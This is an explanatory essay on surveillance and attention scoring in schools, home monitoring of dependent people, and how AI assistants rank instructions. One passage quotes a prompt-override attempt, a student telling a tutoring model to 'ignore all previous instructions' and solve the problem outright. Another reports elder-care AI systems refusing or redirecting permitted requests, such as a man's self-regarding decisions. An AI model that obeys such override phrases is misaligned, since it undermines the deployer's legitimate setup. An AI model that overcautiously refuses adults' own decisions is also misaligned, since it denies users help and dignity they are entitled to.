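In a statement published on November 4, Nanjing University (2026) said that the picture was a personal screenshot taken during online supervision at its Suzhou campus in May. So the 92.63 percent did not come from the new rooms, although it became their symbol. The university also said that it did not collect facial data or identify faces "without authorization", and that it no longer counted raised heads because students now learn in more varied ways. In effect, it had accepted its critics' main point about the measure. A commentator at Jimu News (2026) asked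 whether "no longer" meant that the system had been counting until then.

There was also confusion about grades. The Paper (2026), a Shanghai news site, reported that one teacher had warned a class that the attendance data would directly affect their coursework marks and could even cost them their exam results. The university called this untrue, but a student who had read the teacher's message and was unsure whom to believe would still have been prudent to attend and look attentive.

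The tender documents made the denials harder to accept. 时代周报's *南大智慧教室不采集人脸，“以学生为本”别等花完3152万元才说* (2026), a comment in a Chinese weekly, counted eight uses of the word "face" in the technical requirements and three of "heads-up rate". The contract included 115 media units with built-in face recognition and heads-up calculation. At 7,000 yuan each, they cost about 805,000 yuan, less than 3 percent of the total, though other equipment also supported face detection. The prices are consistent with what the university says it wanted, which was better sound and video, live streaming between campuses and lecture recordings. They also suggest that a university can easily acquire attention scoring as a cheap feature of equipment it wants for other reasons.

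According to The Beijing News (2026), a national platform that rebuts rumors about education defended the university, complaining that people had mistaken options listed in a tender for functions in daily use. That is a fair distinction. The platform also told universities to disclose beforehand what a system can do, what the data are for and whether students have an alternative. The students had raised roughly the same concerns.

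### Consent and gaming

Students told reporters that nobody had asked for their consent. China's personal information law limits cameras and identification equipment in public places to what public security requires, unless the person gives separate consent. Because taking attendance hardly serves public security, 时代周报 concluded that consent was the only remaining legal basis, and doubted that consent would mean much if students could not refuse.

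The other main objection was that students would learn to look attentive for the camera. In a comment for The Paper (2026), Shen Bin pointed out that the position of a student's head does not prove whether the student is paying attention, and that students who posed for better marks would be violating the honesty that scholarship needs. If marks depended on the attention score, the staff would probably know less about their classes than before.

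Lecturers under pressure to raise the rate could game it as well, by spending more time on topics students like and less on theory. A psychology teacher told China Newsweek (2026) that her students look up only when she talks about friendship and romance, and look down again when she returns to theory.

China Newsweek found that one school of Wuhan University gives attendance and the heads-up rate a combined weight of 30 percent when it assesses teaching quality. Lecturers who finish among the university's bottom ten in two consecutive evaluations lose the right to lead a course the following term. Human inspectors did this kind of checking before software did. At a university in Henan, colleagues visit every class, and the college posts low rates in a staff chat group. A teacher there thought the real purpose was to prepare for official inspections of the university. The software therefore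 steers both lecturers and students, since a lecturer who fears a bad score will pressure students to produce a good one.

A university in Shaanxi has had cameras in all its multimedia classrooms for several years. According to an associate professor there, it uses the figures only for research on teaching, and they don't count toward staff appraisals or students' marks. This gives staff and students much less reason to act for the cameras, though students still have to sit under them. The arrangement also depends on a policy that a new administration could change while keeping the same equipment.

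One philosophy lecturer estimated his heads-up rate, the share of students looking up in class, at about 10 percent. He was not worried, because his classmates' favorite teachers had done no better. His university's software can flag a phone held sideways, as if for a game, but a staff member has to go and check. It can't detect whether a student with a laptop is taking notes.

The university in Nanjing publicly dropped the heads-up rate soon after the screenshot spread. Its students were adults with social media accounts and the attention of the national press, and nine-year-olds would have had more trouble getting the measure dropped.

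### Hangzhou, Hong Kong and other early systems

Reuters' *AI cameras in Chinese school detect sleepy students* (2018) brought the Hangzhou system to international attention. Other schools were installing similar equipment, though much of the coverage treated the system as a curiosity. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai magazine, reported that a 16-year-old at a Beijing secondary school found a photograph online of pupils with labels beside them, including "State 3: Answering Questions", and recognized his own school's uniform. The school had not told any of its 3,300 students about the system.

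Caixin Global's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom* (2019) drew on interviews with a dozen students at schools with such systems. One was afraid that slacking off would eventually count against him in university admissions. At another school, students disconnected the cameras before their final exams, one of the few cases in which the people being scored stopped the system themselves.

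A primary school in Zhejiang tried headbands that measured electrical activity in the brain. One teacher said that her pupils answered more loudly and that her class moved up two places in the fourth-grade test rankings. A class can easily move two places by chance. The school suspended the headbands in 2019 after a public outcry.

In Hong Kong, the start-up Find Solution AI sold 4 Little Trees, software that read pupils' expressions through their own computers while they studied at home during the pandemic. CNN reported in 2021 that the number of schools using it had grown from 34 to 83 in a year. The founder said that pupils who learned with it did 10 percent better in exams, but this was the company's own figure. The software had a better justification than most, because a teacher looking at 30 tiny video windows or 30 switched-off cameras couldn't see which pupils weren't following. That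 justification has largely gone now that Hong Kong's schools have returned to ordinary lessons.

Nanjing had a similar dispute in 2019, when China Pharmaceutical University put facial recognition in two pilot classrooms and at its gates, dormitories and library. According to Zhang's *Classroom cams raise debate at university* (2019), the university did this because students had been signing in and leaving or getting friends to sign in for them. Within days an official at China's education ministry said the technology needed restricting and urged schools to be very cautious, but did not ban it. Nanchang University bought facial recognition cameras in 2024 to catch students sleeping or using their phones, and by late 2026 several universities were counting raised heads, according to 财新网's *南京大学AI统计课堂“抬头率”争议* (2026).

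### Facial recognition beyond China

Software identifies pupils far more reliably than it judges their moods. But a school that has installed cameras and a database of faces to take attendance already has most of what it needs to score attention, and may only have to buy a software update.

*Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools*, a November 2026 survey by the campaign group Privacy International, gives examples from several countries. The Indian state of Karnataka plans face-scan attendance in more than 52,000 schools, linked to a database that verifies who receives free midday meals. A Texas school district has installed facial recognition at 32 entryways, while New York State has banned it from schools. Nearly 1,000 schools in China and more than 60 institutions in Russia reportedly have it. In Serbia, investigators discovered cameras capable of facial recognition only by going through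 procurement records, much as journalists did in Nanjing.

The group wants the technology out of schools and chose its examples accordingly, but its point about consent has some official support. In 2019, Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor over a three-week trial in which a school used facial recognition to take attendance for 22 pupils. The school had obtained consent, but the authority held that it was invalid because pupils depend too heavily on their school to be free to refuse.

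### The pupil a busy teacher misses

Teachers do miss things, so these systems shouldn't be dismissed just because some of their buyers want tidy statistics. A teacher immediately notices a boy who throws a pencil, but may not notice until the test that a quiet girl stopped understanding fractions three weeks ago. The philosophy lecturer in China Newsweek's report teaches classes of 50 to 100. When an inspector called the roll in one of them, ten students were missing, though the electronic sign-in had shown only three absences.

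A teacher's own judgment is also imperfect. She has favorites, gets tired and looks more often at the front rows. A system that prompted her to check on a quiet pupil could help that pupil even if it were often wrong, as long as all she did was check.

A cheaper way to get the same information is to ask pupils two questions on a slip of paper at the end of the lesson. Their answers would also show who can't add fractions, which a camera can't detect. Pupils know they are answering the questions and can leave one blank. A school considering cameras should find out how many struggling pupils the cameras identify that the slips don't.

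### A 15 percent rise in participation

Supporters of emotion detection can point to *Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments* (Gutiérrez, Villegas-Ch and Luján-Mora, 2025), which tested a system with 150 students in a technology faculty in Ecuador and reported a 15 percent rise in participation and 12 percent better grades. The system worked through Moodle, an online learning platform, and inferred emotions from students' faces, voices and writing.

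The design included several privacy protections. It used federated learning, in which each student's phone or laptop trains its own copy of the model and sends only the resulting adjustments to a central server, which averages them. The photographs and recordings stay on the device. Students gave explicit consent and could withdraw it and have their data deleted. Teachers saw emotional trends for the whole class, and students received encouraging messages or tips on concentration.

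The evidence for the benefits is much weaker. The researchers compared one semester before the system was introduced with an equivalent semester after it, and they describe no control group. Average engagement rose from 67.5 to 77.6 percent, a relative increase of 15 percent, and average performance rose from 71.2 to 79.7 percent. Other differences between the two semesters could have contributed to these gains, such as an easier exam, a new lecturer or the students' extra half-year of experience.

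The measure of engagement, which counted forum interactions, assignment submissions and requests for feedback on Moodle, is also a problem. A student who gets a friendly message on Moodle is likely to open Moodle and click on something, whether or not the software identified her mood correctly. Teachers also used the reports to adjust workloads when stress seemed high around midterms, and lighter workloads can improve grades by themselves.

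A fairer test would randomly assign classes to receive either the emotion-based messages or equally friendly messages sent at random times. If both groups did equally well, the university could keep the messages and remove the camera. The CalmReminder trial made a similar comparison.

Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge that the contribution of federated learning is hard to isolate. The contribution of emotion detection, which is what a university would be paying for, is also hard to isolate.

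### What a face can tell a computer

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 research review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, examined whether people who feel a certain emotion reliably make the expected face, whether that face is specific to that emotion, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. On average, people scowl only about 30 percent of the time when they are angry. That is more often than chance would predict, but they also scowl when they are concentrating, confused or hearing a bad joke. The review concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl, as much emotion-recognition technology tries to do.

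In a later meta-analysis, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled studies that had induced an emotion in people and recorded their faces. They also found little support for the classic theory. The full expression it predicts appeared in about 13 percent of cases, and part of it in about 23 percent.

More computing power doesn't solve this. If a pupil's anger usually leaves no scowl, even a perfect scowl detector will miss most of it. Combining the face with the voice and the situation may help, which is a reasonable argument for using several signals, but someone still has to supply correct labels for training. The face model in the Ecuadorian study started from a well-known collection of 213 photographs of ten Japanese women posing expressions, and the voice model started from recordings by professional actors. The researchers later added larger collections and adjusted the models on students'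 devices. A student who is frustrated with a programming exercise may look completely blank, unlike an actor who has been told to look frustrated.

Two educational psychologists checked 120 of the system's classifications of students' writing. They agreed with about 85 percent of the happiness labels and 70 percent of the anxiety labels. The reviewers compared the labels with the students' behavior and written answers, so they were inferring emotions, as the system was. Asking the students how they felt would have been a better test.

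These systems are especially likely to mislabel autistic pupils. A meta-analysis by Trevisan, Hoskyn and Birmingham (2018) found that autistic people make facial expressions less often and for less time than others, though not less intensely. Brewer and colleagues (2016) had autistic and non-autistic people pose emotions, and viewers recognized the autistic people's expressions less well, even when the viewers were also autistic. This second result suggests that autistic expressions vary from person to person, so adding a few hundred autistic faces to the training pictures might not be enough.

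Posture has the same problem. A boy who rocks while he listens may be rocking to help himself listen, but a system trained on still children could label him restless. Looking away can also reflect effort. Glenberg and colleagues found in 1998 that people avert their gaze more as questions get harder, and that doing so helps them remember. An attention score based on gaze can therefore fall when a pupil starts to think.

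### How many of the flags would be right

Even a fairly accurate detector would wrongly flag many pupils as disengaged, because most pupils are engaged most of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of pupils are disengaged at a given moment and that the detector has a sensitivity and a specificity of 85 percent. It would flag 85 of every 100 disengaged pupils, but also 15 of every 100 engaged ones. Among 1,000 pupils, it would flag 85 who are disengaged and 135 who are engaged, so about 61 percent of its flags would be wrong.

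Out of 1,000 pupils, 100 are disengaged, and the detector flags 85 of them. The other 900 are engaged, and it wrongly flags 15 percent of those, or 135. That makes 220 flags, of which 85 are right:

0.85 × 0.10 / (0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90) ≈ 0.39

When 10 percent of pupils are disengaged, only about 39 percent of the detector's flags are correct. If 40 percent were disengaged, about 79 percent of its flags would be correct, so a vendor can make the detector look better by demonstrating it in a dull lesson. For 90 percent of flags to be correct when only 10 percent of pupils are disengaged, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 percent of engaged pupils.

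The same caution applies to the Ecuadorian system's advertised precision of 87 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are right, so it depends on how common each emotion was in the test data. In a group where anxiety is rarer, a larger share of the same model's anxiety flags would be wrong.

A flag that is right 39 percent of the time still has some value to a teacher, who would find a disengaged pupil only 10 percent of the time by picking at random. If the school stores the flags and shows them to parents, however, most of the entries in that record will be false.

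False flags add up over repeated checks. With one check a minute, an engaged pupil would collect an average of six in a 40-minute lesson. Acting only on pupils who exceed, say, 15 flags would work well against random errors, but not when the system repeatedly misreads a boy because he rocks when he listens. He would exceed the limit in lesson after lesson, and the adults would become more certain that he wasn't paying attention as the system gathered more data.

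### What the European Union bans

The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, except where the system is intended for "medical or safety reasons". The ban covers selling such a system for that purpose as well as using it. It has applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The law's preamble lists the technology's main shortcomings as limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability, the same three that Barrett and colleagues had identified. It adds that the imbalance of power at work and in education makes these systems more harmful there.

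Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban, a school may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. It may use the technology in role-play, for example to train actors or teachers, if the results can't affect anyone's marks or certification. Eye tracking that checks where a student is looking during an online exam is outside the ban because it doesn't infer an emotion.

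The ban also covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about the body or behavior, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. It does not cover software that guesses a student's mood from the words of an essay. A European university copying the Ecuadorian system would have to drop the face and voice models but could probably keep the one that reads forum posts, although a student might find it just as intrusive.

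Nanjing's heads-up rate would be a borderline case. The preamble says that detecting an obvious expression or gesture, such as a head movement, does not count as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. A university could argue that it was only counting raised heads, but if it called the result an attention score, it would be doing what the guidelines prohibit. The same measurement could therefore be legal or illegal depending on its label, though a regulator would presumably look at how staff used the numbers.

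The guidelines do not bind courts, and companies have complained that the limits are unclear. Nearly half of the roughly 400 replies to the Commission's consultation came from industry. Respondents asked for concrete examples of what was allowed and warned that vague definitions could catch ordinary software. A vendor can also object that the law bars schools from using even a detector that has proved itself in a proper trial. This is a real drawback but a small one at present, because no classroom system has come close to that standard, and lawmakers could add an exception if one did. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying several other parts of the Act but left this ban unchanged.

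### When therapy takes place in a school

Many autistic children get therapy at school, so the exception for medical reasons matters more to them than to most pupils. The preamble mentions systems intended for therapeutic use. The Commission reads this narrowly, as uses such as those of medical devices with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. The exception does not cover monitoring general wellbeing, so even a system intended to detect depression or burnout among students would remain prohibited.

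On that reading, a speech therapist in a special school could use a certified device to infer a child's distress as part of treatment, but a class teacher could not use the same device to see who was bored during a lesson. An uncertified app would not qualify, even if it claimed to improve pupils' emotional wellbeing.

A distress alarm for a child who can't speak is harder to classify. If it warns staff that a girl is about to bang her head, the school could argue that it needs the alarm for her safety. If it mainly alerts staff when she is upset, it looks like the monitoring of wellbeing that the Commission excludes. She might benefit from both kinds of alert, so the ban could deprive her of something useful.

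If an autistic boy wore emotion-coaching glasses at school as treatment, the software would infer the emotions of classmates who were not patients and whose parents had not consented. The exception depends on the system's purpose, so certified glasses might be allowed, but the classmates could reasonably object.

The ban does little about the goals that autistic critics of behavior therapy object to most. Software can track and discourage a child's hand-flapping, or reward him for facing the teacher, without inferring any emotion, so the ban does not apply to it. A system that detected that this made him miserable would be banned unless it qualified as medical or safety equipment.

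## Monitoring at home for people who depend on caregivers

The European Union's ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools but not homes, where a parent can put up a camera without asking anyone's permission. Home monitoring tends to be simpler than classroom monitoring. A watch shows where a child is, or a sensor shows that a bedroom door has opened, and an adult decides what to do. Caregivers mostly use these devices to keep someone safe, and without them an adult may have to stay in the same room or lock the door.

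### Monitored independence

Xiang and colleagues use "monitored independence" to describe a child having more freedom because a parent can still watch and step in. In the summer of 2026 they interviewed five mothers of autistic children aged 8 to 11 about the speakers, cameras, locks and watches in their homes. They also analyzed 76 posts from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, 47 of them explicitly about autism.

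One of the posts was about a five-year-old who wanted to go out alone. He could use a watch to tell his parent that he was buying ice cream or riding a bus, while the parent followed his location. Few parents would let a five-year-old do this without any contact, so he probably could not have gone out alone without the watch.

The boy who shouted at his mother not to follow him is a harder case. She knew that the watch tracked him all the time, but she told the interviewers that without it, "I do not feel at ease". The watch protects him much better against getting lost than against traffic, because it can show her which street he is on but can't stop him from stepping in front of a car. Practice at crossing roads would protect him more from traffic, though it would take longer and might never make him safe enough to go alone.

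Another mother went to see a film after her daughter had fallen asleep. When she got an alert that the girl had left her bedroom, she spoke to her daughter through the device, then appeared on video, and then drove home. Xiang and colleagues include this as an example of monitored independence. Parents need evenings out, and the alert made this one safer, but it was the mother who gained some independence, so the case is weak evidence that monitoring gives children more freedom.

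Four of the five mothers said they had trouble getting a child to wear a watch. The boy who disliked being followed didn't know how to answer when he got several calls in a row, so he hit the vibrating watch and finally threw it onto the sofa. His mother stopped making repeated calls. She now insists on the watch only when he goes out or attends school, and she keeps cameras out of the bedroom and bathroom. Another mother leaves her cameras covered or switched off until she thinks she needs them.

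These rules tie monitoring to a particular danger, which makes them easier to defend than leaving a camera on all day just because it is there. Xiang and colleagues want manufacturers to build in similar limits, such as sharing a child's location during a journey but not at home, or sending an alert about one event instead of streaming video. Each family now has to set such limits itself.

The researchers did not interview any children, so everything they report about how a child felt is an adult's interpretation. They also recruited mothers who already had experience with smart-home devices, and five interviews can't show how common these arrangements are. A follow-up study could ask the children what they think of the watch, with pictures or gestures if necessary, and count how often they go out alone before and after getting one.

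### AI that tells an adult to ask the family

Adults with mild memory problems can describe what this kind of protection feels like. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied how 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment used generative AI. They recruited participants through community health centers and hospitals and interviewed 31 directly, 22 with mild impairment and 9 with moderate. For the other 14, including all 11 with severe impairment, they interviewed a doctor or relative instead. The participants had used medical question-answering assistants, health apps, memory exercises and companion chatbots, often in combination.

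The researchers found five ways these systems protected or supported their users. Some limited what the AI would say about health. Some required another person to approve an action, or sent abnormal health data straight to a caregiver. Others asked questions to jog the user's memory instead of giving the answer, cut long chats short, or warned about recording and other risks.

A 67-year-old man with mild impairment asked whether his dizziness was serious. The system answered that there were many possible causes and he should contact a doctor. He trusted it more because it didn't give a definite answer it couldn't support. But he resented it when the system referred him to his family about matters he could decide himself. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he told the interviewers.

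Another man, aged 60, tried to change the time of a reminder, but the app required face recognition from a second person. That check might prevent a missed dose if the reminder was for heart medication, but if it was for a television program, he was being treated like a child for no benefit. He also disliked being led through tasks step by step when he was tired, and said that this kind of care made him "suffocate".

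Even limits on the AI's answers could go too far. One man wanted a general idea of what might be wrong with him, but the AI told him every time to see a doctor. A woman complained that the accessibility features had become barriers, because a task she could once do alone now took many steps and involved other people.

Caregivers were more positive about the checks. One doctor liked having a person involved who could be held accountable, and another was relieved when a system flagged an answer as uncertain. Their concern is reasonable, since a wrong answer about medication, stated confidently, could seriously harm someone who can't judge it. The study found that the checks had drawbacks for some users, but it did not measure whether any of them prevented harm.

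Complaints were much rarer among people with severe impairment. One caregiver said of a woman in her care, "She just does whatever she's told." Another said the family pressed the buttons for a man, who then followed their instructions. Some people may be content with less information. A 69-year-old man with moderate impairment said that the limited information would once have made him angry but now suited him. The researchers interviewed different people at a single point in time, so they could not tell whether any one person's objections had faded.

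Meng and colleagues noticed a problem with how such systems are evaluated. Once a person can no longer explain what is wrong with an app, caregivers judge it instead, and they mostly value safety and oversight. An app that takes over more of the person's decisions could therefore get better reviews. They recommend asking users for their opinions while their impairment is still mild, and letting them mark the decisions they think they can make themselves. Developers could start with decisions about when reminders appear.

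### Relational autonomy at a day center

Some adults have always depended on others to interpret what they need. For *SocialMirror*, Mastroberardino, Ai and colleagues (2026) asked educators at an Italian day center for adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities what kind of monitoring would help. Staff at the center have to watch several people at once and often can't take a break.

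For one educator, the important kind of independence was "relational autonomy", which includes recognizing your own emotions and those of the people around you. "Autonomy is not about knowing how to run the washing machine," the educator told the researchers. A man who can do his own laundry but panics whenever a friend cries, for example, will still need someone nearby. The educators were especially worried that one person's distress would spread to the rest of the group.

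The educators thought an alert would be most useful in the break after lunch, when staff step away and the attendees spend time together. If software could warn staff about growing tension, they could stay out of the room for longer, which would give the adults a form of monitored independence. The educators wanted occasional alerts instead of continuous supervision, and a system that learned what was normal for each person.

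The researchers recorded 13 adults with two cameras over four days in March 2026. Legal guardians gave informed consent, and the adults agreed verbally and could withdraw. Software reduced each person to a moving skeleton of points, and the researchers released these data without the video. The dataset is for training and testing software, and the center does not use it to send alerts.

The first tests suggest that useful alerts are a long way off. One model sorted two-second clips into standing up, sitting down, a closed posture, and disengaged or repetitive behavior. On the first camera, its average success rate across the four categories was 30 percent, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. It recognized only 54 of 1,929 clips of disengaged or repetitive behavior. A second model tried to distinguish friendly touch from two people standing close or facing each other. On a set with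 equal numbers of each, it was right 37 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Neither test included tension, one of the things the educators most wanted to catch, because there were too few examples.

The category of disengaged or repetitive behavior is also worrying because it combines turning away from the group with repetitive movement. The researchers merged the two because they had few clips of either, and they warn that the combined label does not show that someone is disengaged. If a developer ignored that warning, staff might try to stop a man's contented rocking just to end the alerts.

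The educators helped choose what the software should look for, but the 13 adults did not. An alert to staff would not make anyone better at recognizing emotions. An educator who hurries in and separates two people may calm the room without either of them learning anything. If she instead asks them what happened and helps them sort it out, the alert could serve the educators' own idea of autonomy.

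### Tracking people with dementia

The best-known example of this trade-off in dementia care is the location tracker. Between 15 and 60 percent of people with dementia wander, according to *Ethical perspectives on GPS tracking for people with dementia*, and they may get lost and come to serious harm. Caregivers have traditionally responded with barriers, physical restraints and drugs. A GPS bracelet is milder than these, but it takes away some of the privacy a person would have on an untracked walk. Whether it makes someone freer therefore depends on what their caregivers would do without it.

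In the interviews reported in *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, relatives hoped that a tracking bracelet would let people with dementia shop and take walks without a companion. One relative imagined having dementia herself and thought the bracelet would be "a good way to maintain my independence", since otherwise someone would have to go everywhere with her. People with dementia also saw the benefits, but they thought the bracelet would particularly help those whose dementia was advanced.

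The equipment can give the wearer some control. *A Dashboard for Managing an Ecosystem and People With Dementia* describes a pilot study with a small tracker that people wear on a necklace or belt or keep in a pocket. A geofence, a boundary drawn on a digital map, can mark out a permitted area. The wearer can also press a button to call a caregiver, so the device can help a woman who realizes she is lost, as well as a son who wants to know where she is.

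The same pilot includes Tessa, a small robot that speaks reminders, suggests activities and plays music. Caregivers write and schedule its messages in a web app. A man may find it more pleasant to hear "It's time for a walk" from a robot than to hear it again from his tired daughter, but he may not know that she chose the words. Tessa also recognizes only yes and no, so if his knee hurts, he can refuse the walk but can't explain why.

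There is less evidence that trackers work than their popularity suggests. Kim, Hwang and Hwang (2025), in *Feasibility and effects of using location‐tracking devices to individuals living with dementia*, noted that researchers know little about how effective the devices are for this group. Many of the carers interviewed for *Dementia family carers' needs and wants for technological solutions* suggested GPS trackers, but none had used one. Some expected the person to forget to take it along. One carer half-jokingly proposed implanting a chip in their father. He could not forget an implant, but he also could not choose to leave it at home. When a relative finds a tracker left at home, they can't always tell whether the person forgot it or left it on purpose.

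A fair trial would have to measure more than whether families like the device. *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well‐being* explains that the English trial ATTILA compared a wider package of home technology with basic equipment such as a smoke alarm and a pendant alarm. The trial's protocol, *Does telecare prolong community living in dementia?*, set a target of 500 participants and made time until moving into institutional care and cost-effectiveness primary outcomes. Many people want to stay at home, so the first is a much better measure than how often relatives open an app. But it doesn't show how much freedom people have at home, including whether their families let them go out to see friends.

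### Whose worry the device relieves

Caregivers have strong reasons to want monitoring. One carer repeatedly had to interrupt work to deal with the police because a relative with dementia forgot to pay in shops. *AI Caretaker* describes relatives who check cameras during working hours because the person they care for is home alone. The fear is even more pressing for parents of a child with epilepsy, because a child having a seizure can't call for help. A parent who gets up several times a night to check will be exhausted the next day.

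Relief for the caregiver can also help the person who depends on them. A mother who has slept is likely to be more patient, and a daughter who can keep her job may be able to continue caring for her father at home. Dismissing the use of a device as selfish just because the caregiver likes it would be unfair.

A device can reassure a caregiver without helping the user. Suppose a man with early dementia has always walked to the bakery alone. His son gives him a tracker and feels better, but the father's life hasn't changed, except that his son now knows where he is. If the son starts phoning whenever his father takes a different route, the father may go out less than before. Xiang and colleagues similarly warn against treating a caregiver's convenience as a benefit to a child, or more use of a device as more independence.

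Families can test this by asking what the person can do now that they couldn't before. The five-year-old with the watch could buy ice cream. A woman whose family used to lock the front door might be able to sit in the garden. If nobody can name anything, the device mainly serves the caregiver and should burden the user as little as possible. For example, a sensor that reports only a possible seizure intrudes much less on a sleeping child's privacy than a camera above the bed.

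The caregiver may not get relief either. One mother in Xiang and colleagues' study had to calm her son when a smart speaker misunderstood him, work out what he had meant, and rephrase the question so the speaker could answer. Other parents adjusted settings, limited the hours of use or looked for help with subscriptions and repairs. A carer in the dementia interviews had considered a front-door alarm but didn't use one because it might frighten the person they cared for.

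### One assistant for the household, or one each

Most of these devices have one main user and one caregiver, but an AI assistant for a whole household has to serve several people who want different things. In *Plural Voices, Single Agent*, Chandra and Navneet (2025) argue that a single assistant should serve them all. Their app, AgoraNest, answers everyone with a small language model, Agora-4B, and adapts its language to children, older people and neurodivergent users.

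In one test, four members of a household made conflicting requests at midnight. A child wanted to play something noisy, and an adult wanted to celebrate. A neurodivergent person was feeling low and wanted quiet, while an older person wanted the lights, television and music off. Agora-4B received all four requests and suggested a compromise. When the researchers gave each person a different model instead, several of the models produced irrelevant text or no solution.

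This doesn't show that separate assistants are worse, because the researchers had trained Agora-4B for such conflicts and the other models may have been bad at the task. A fairer test would have used four copies of Agora-4B. The reported rates of safety violations are also inconsistent. The abstract gives 0 percent for the single assistant and 7 percent for the alternative, but the introduction gives 1.5 and 4.2 percent. In a larger comparison scored by another language model, Agora-4B got 85.3 points out of 100 and the best combination of separate models got 84.5. The 36 people who tried the app rated it 4.2 out of 5 on average, but their sessions were short and mostly free of the quarrels of ordinary family life.

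AgoraNest also reports on children. Every evening at nine it sends parents a summary of how their child has used the assistant, and it alerts them immediately if the child brings up subjects such as self-harm, drugs or sex. An alert about self-harm could save a child's life. The nightly summary is harder to justify, because parents get it even when nothing is wrong. Parental controls on chatbots raise the same problem, but a household assistant may also hear much of what a child says at home. One child in the design workshops had been embarrassed when an assistant answered a private question out loud.

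Users can choose how much AgoraNest does on its own, from "Manual" to "Autonomous". This setting divides control between a person and the AI, but it doesn't determine who has control within the family. If a girl chooses Manual because she wants to make her own decisions, AgoraNest will presumably still report on her at nine o'clock.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared shared and separate assistants much more carefully in *Worse Together*. They built 77 scenarios in which several people needed the same limited resource, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. In some runs one AI agent acted for everybody, and in others each person had an agent that could message the other agents. None of the scenarios involved caring for someone at home, so the results can only suggest what might go wrong there.

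The single agent did better than the teams in all four settings. In the group orders and bookings, one person made a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent honored such requests about twice as often as the teams did. In 94 to 99 percent of the completed team runs, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in time, but it had read the request before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent.

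A simple rule fixed much of this. The researchers repeated runs in which a team had failed, but blocked ordering until the agent had read everything. With Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, the team then honored the request in 73 percent of the repeated runs, compared with 46 percent when the researchers changed nothing. In the clinic, where patients' agents competed for urgent appointments, better instructions raised the success rate of the Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the original single agent. These results suggest that separate assistants can work well together if somebody gives them good rules.

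A single agent can coordinate a household because it has information about what everyone wants, but this means that an assistant that arranges bath times and lighting for the family may also have a record of what a teenager asked it in private. A separate assistant could keep her questions private and press for what she wants when her parents disagree, but only if the person who set it up allowed it to. In most families that person would be a parent, and if the assistant reports to her mother, the teenager has no more privacy than she would with a shared one.

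Unlike Paliskara and colleagues' patients, who had no authority over one another, parents have authority over their children. A parent who notices that the family assistant has ignored a request can complain or change the settings. But a grandfather with dementia may forget that he asked for dim lights in the evening, and if the assistant loses his request, perhaps nobody else will notice.

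## Chat assistants: who sets their goals, and what training on approval does

Many families have a teenager who uses ChatGPT, while few own an assistant built for a household. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that 67 percent of 9- to 17-year-olds have used AI chatbots and 40 percent of the age group mentioned ChatGPT, far more than any other chatbot. A general assistant like this has no built-in target behavior, such as calm hands or a raised head. Its behavior in a conversation depends on the company that trained the model, whoever built the app around it, and the person typing.

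### How an assistant ranks instructions

When a school wants an AI math tutor, the school or a software firm it hires usually pays to use a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic rather than training its own. The school or firm also writes standing instructions for the model, which pupils normally don't see. The model receives those instructions along with whatever a pupil types. Because the two can conflict, the model's developer trains it to give some instructions priority over others.

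OpenAI publishes its order of priority for instructions in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Root rules come first. They can appear only in the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's other instructions come next, followed by those of the "developer" (OpenAI's word for the deployer) and then the user's. Guidelines come last. They are weak defaults, for example about tone, that the model can drop if the context suggests the user would prefer something else.

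OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, included an example in which a tutoring company has told the model to guide students with hints and not to give away the full solution at once. A student then tells the model to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI wanted the model to keep giving hints, because the company's instructions outrank the student's. Most people would accept that result, since the student is there to learn math. But the same ranking would also apply to a company instruction that did nothing for the student, such as a rule against discussing a rival's textbook.

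OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and organized it around five values. Its models should stick to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, help people make their own decisions, and take care over their work and the people it affects. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

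Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI passage about people who ask for something they may later regret, such as help with an angry email. OpenAI doesn't want a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" or one that privately decides what the user really wants. It wants the model to raise the likely consequences and then leave the decision to the user. This is good advice for an adult writing an angry email, but it is harder to apply to a 13-year-old, whose parents have a duty to overrule some of her decisions.

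Anthropic ranks instructions too, but relies more on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the character and values that the company wants its assistant Claude to have. Claude should trust Anthropic most, then "operators" (deployers), and then users. It should treat an operator somewhat like a reasonably trusted employer and a user somewhat like a reasonably trusted adult member of the public. The order isn't strict, because users keep some protections that no operator can remove. Operators may limit what Claude does for users, but they may not use it to work against them. Regardless of an operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should also never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

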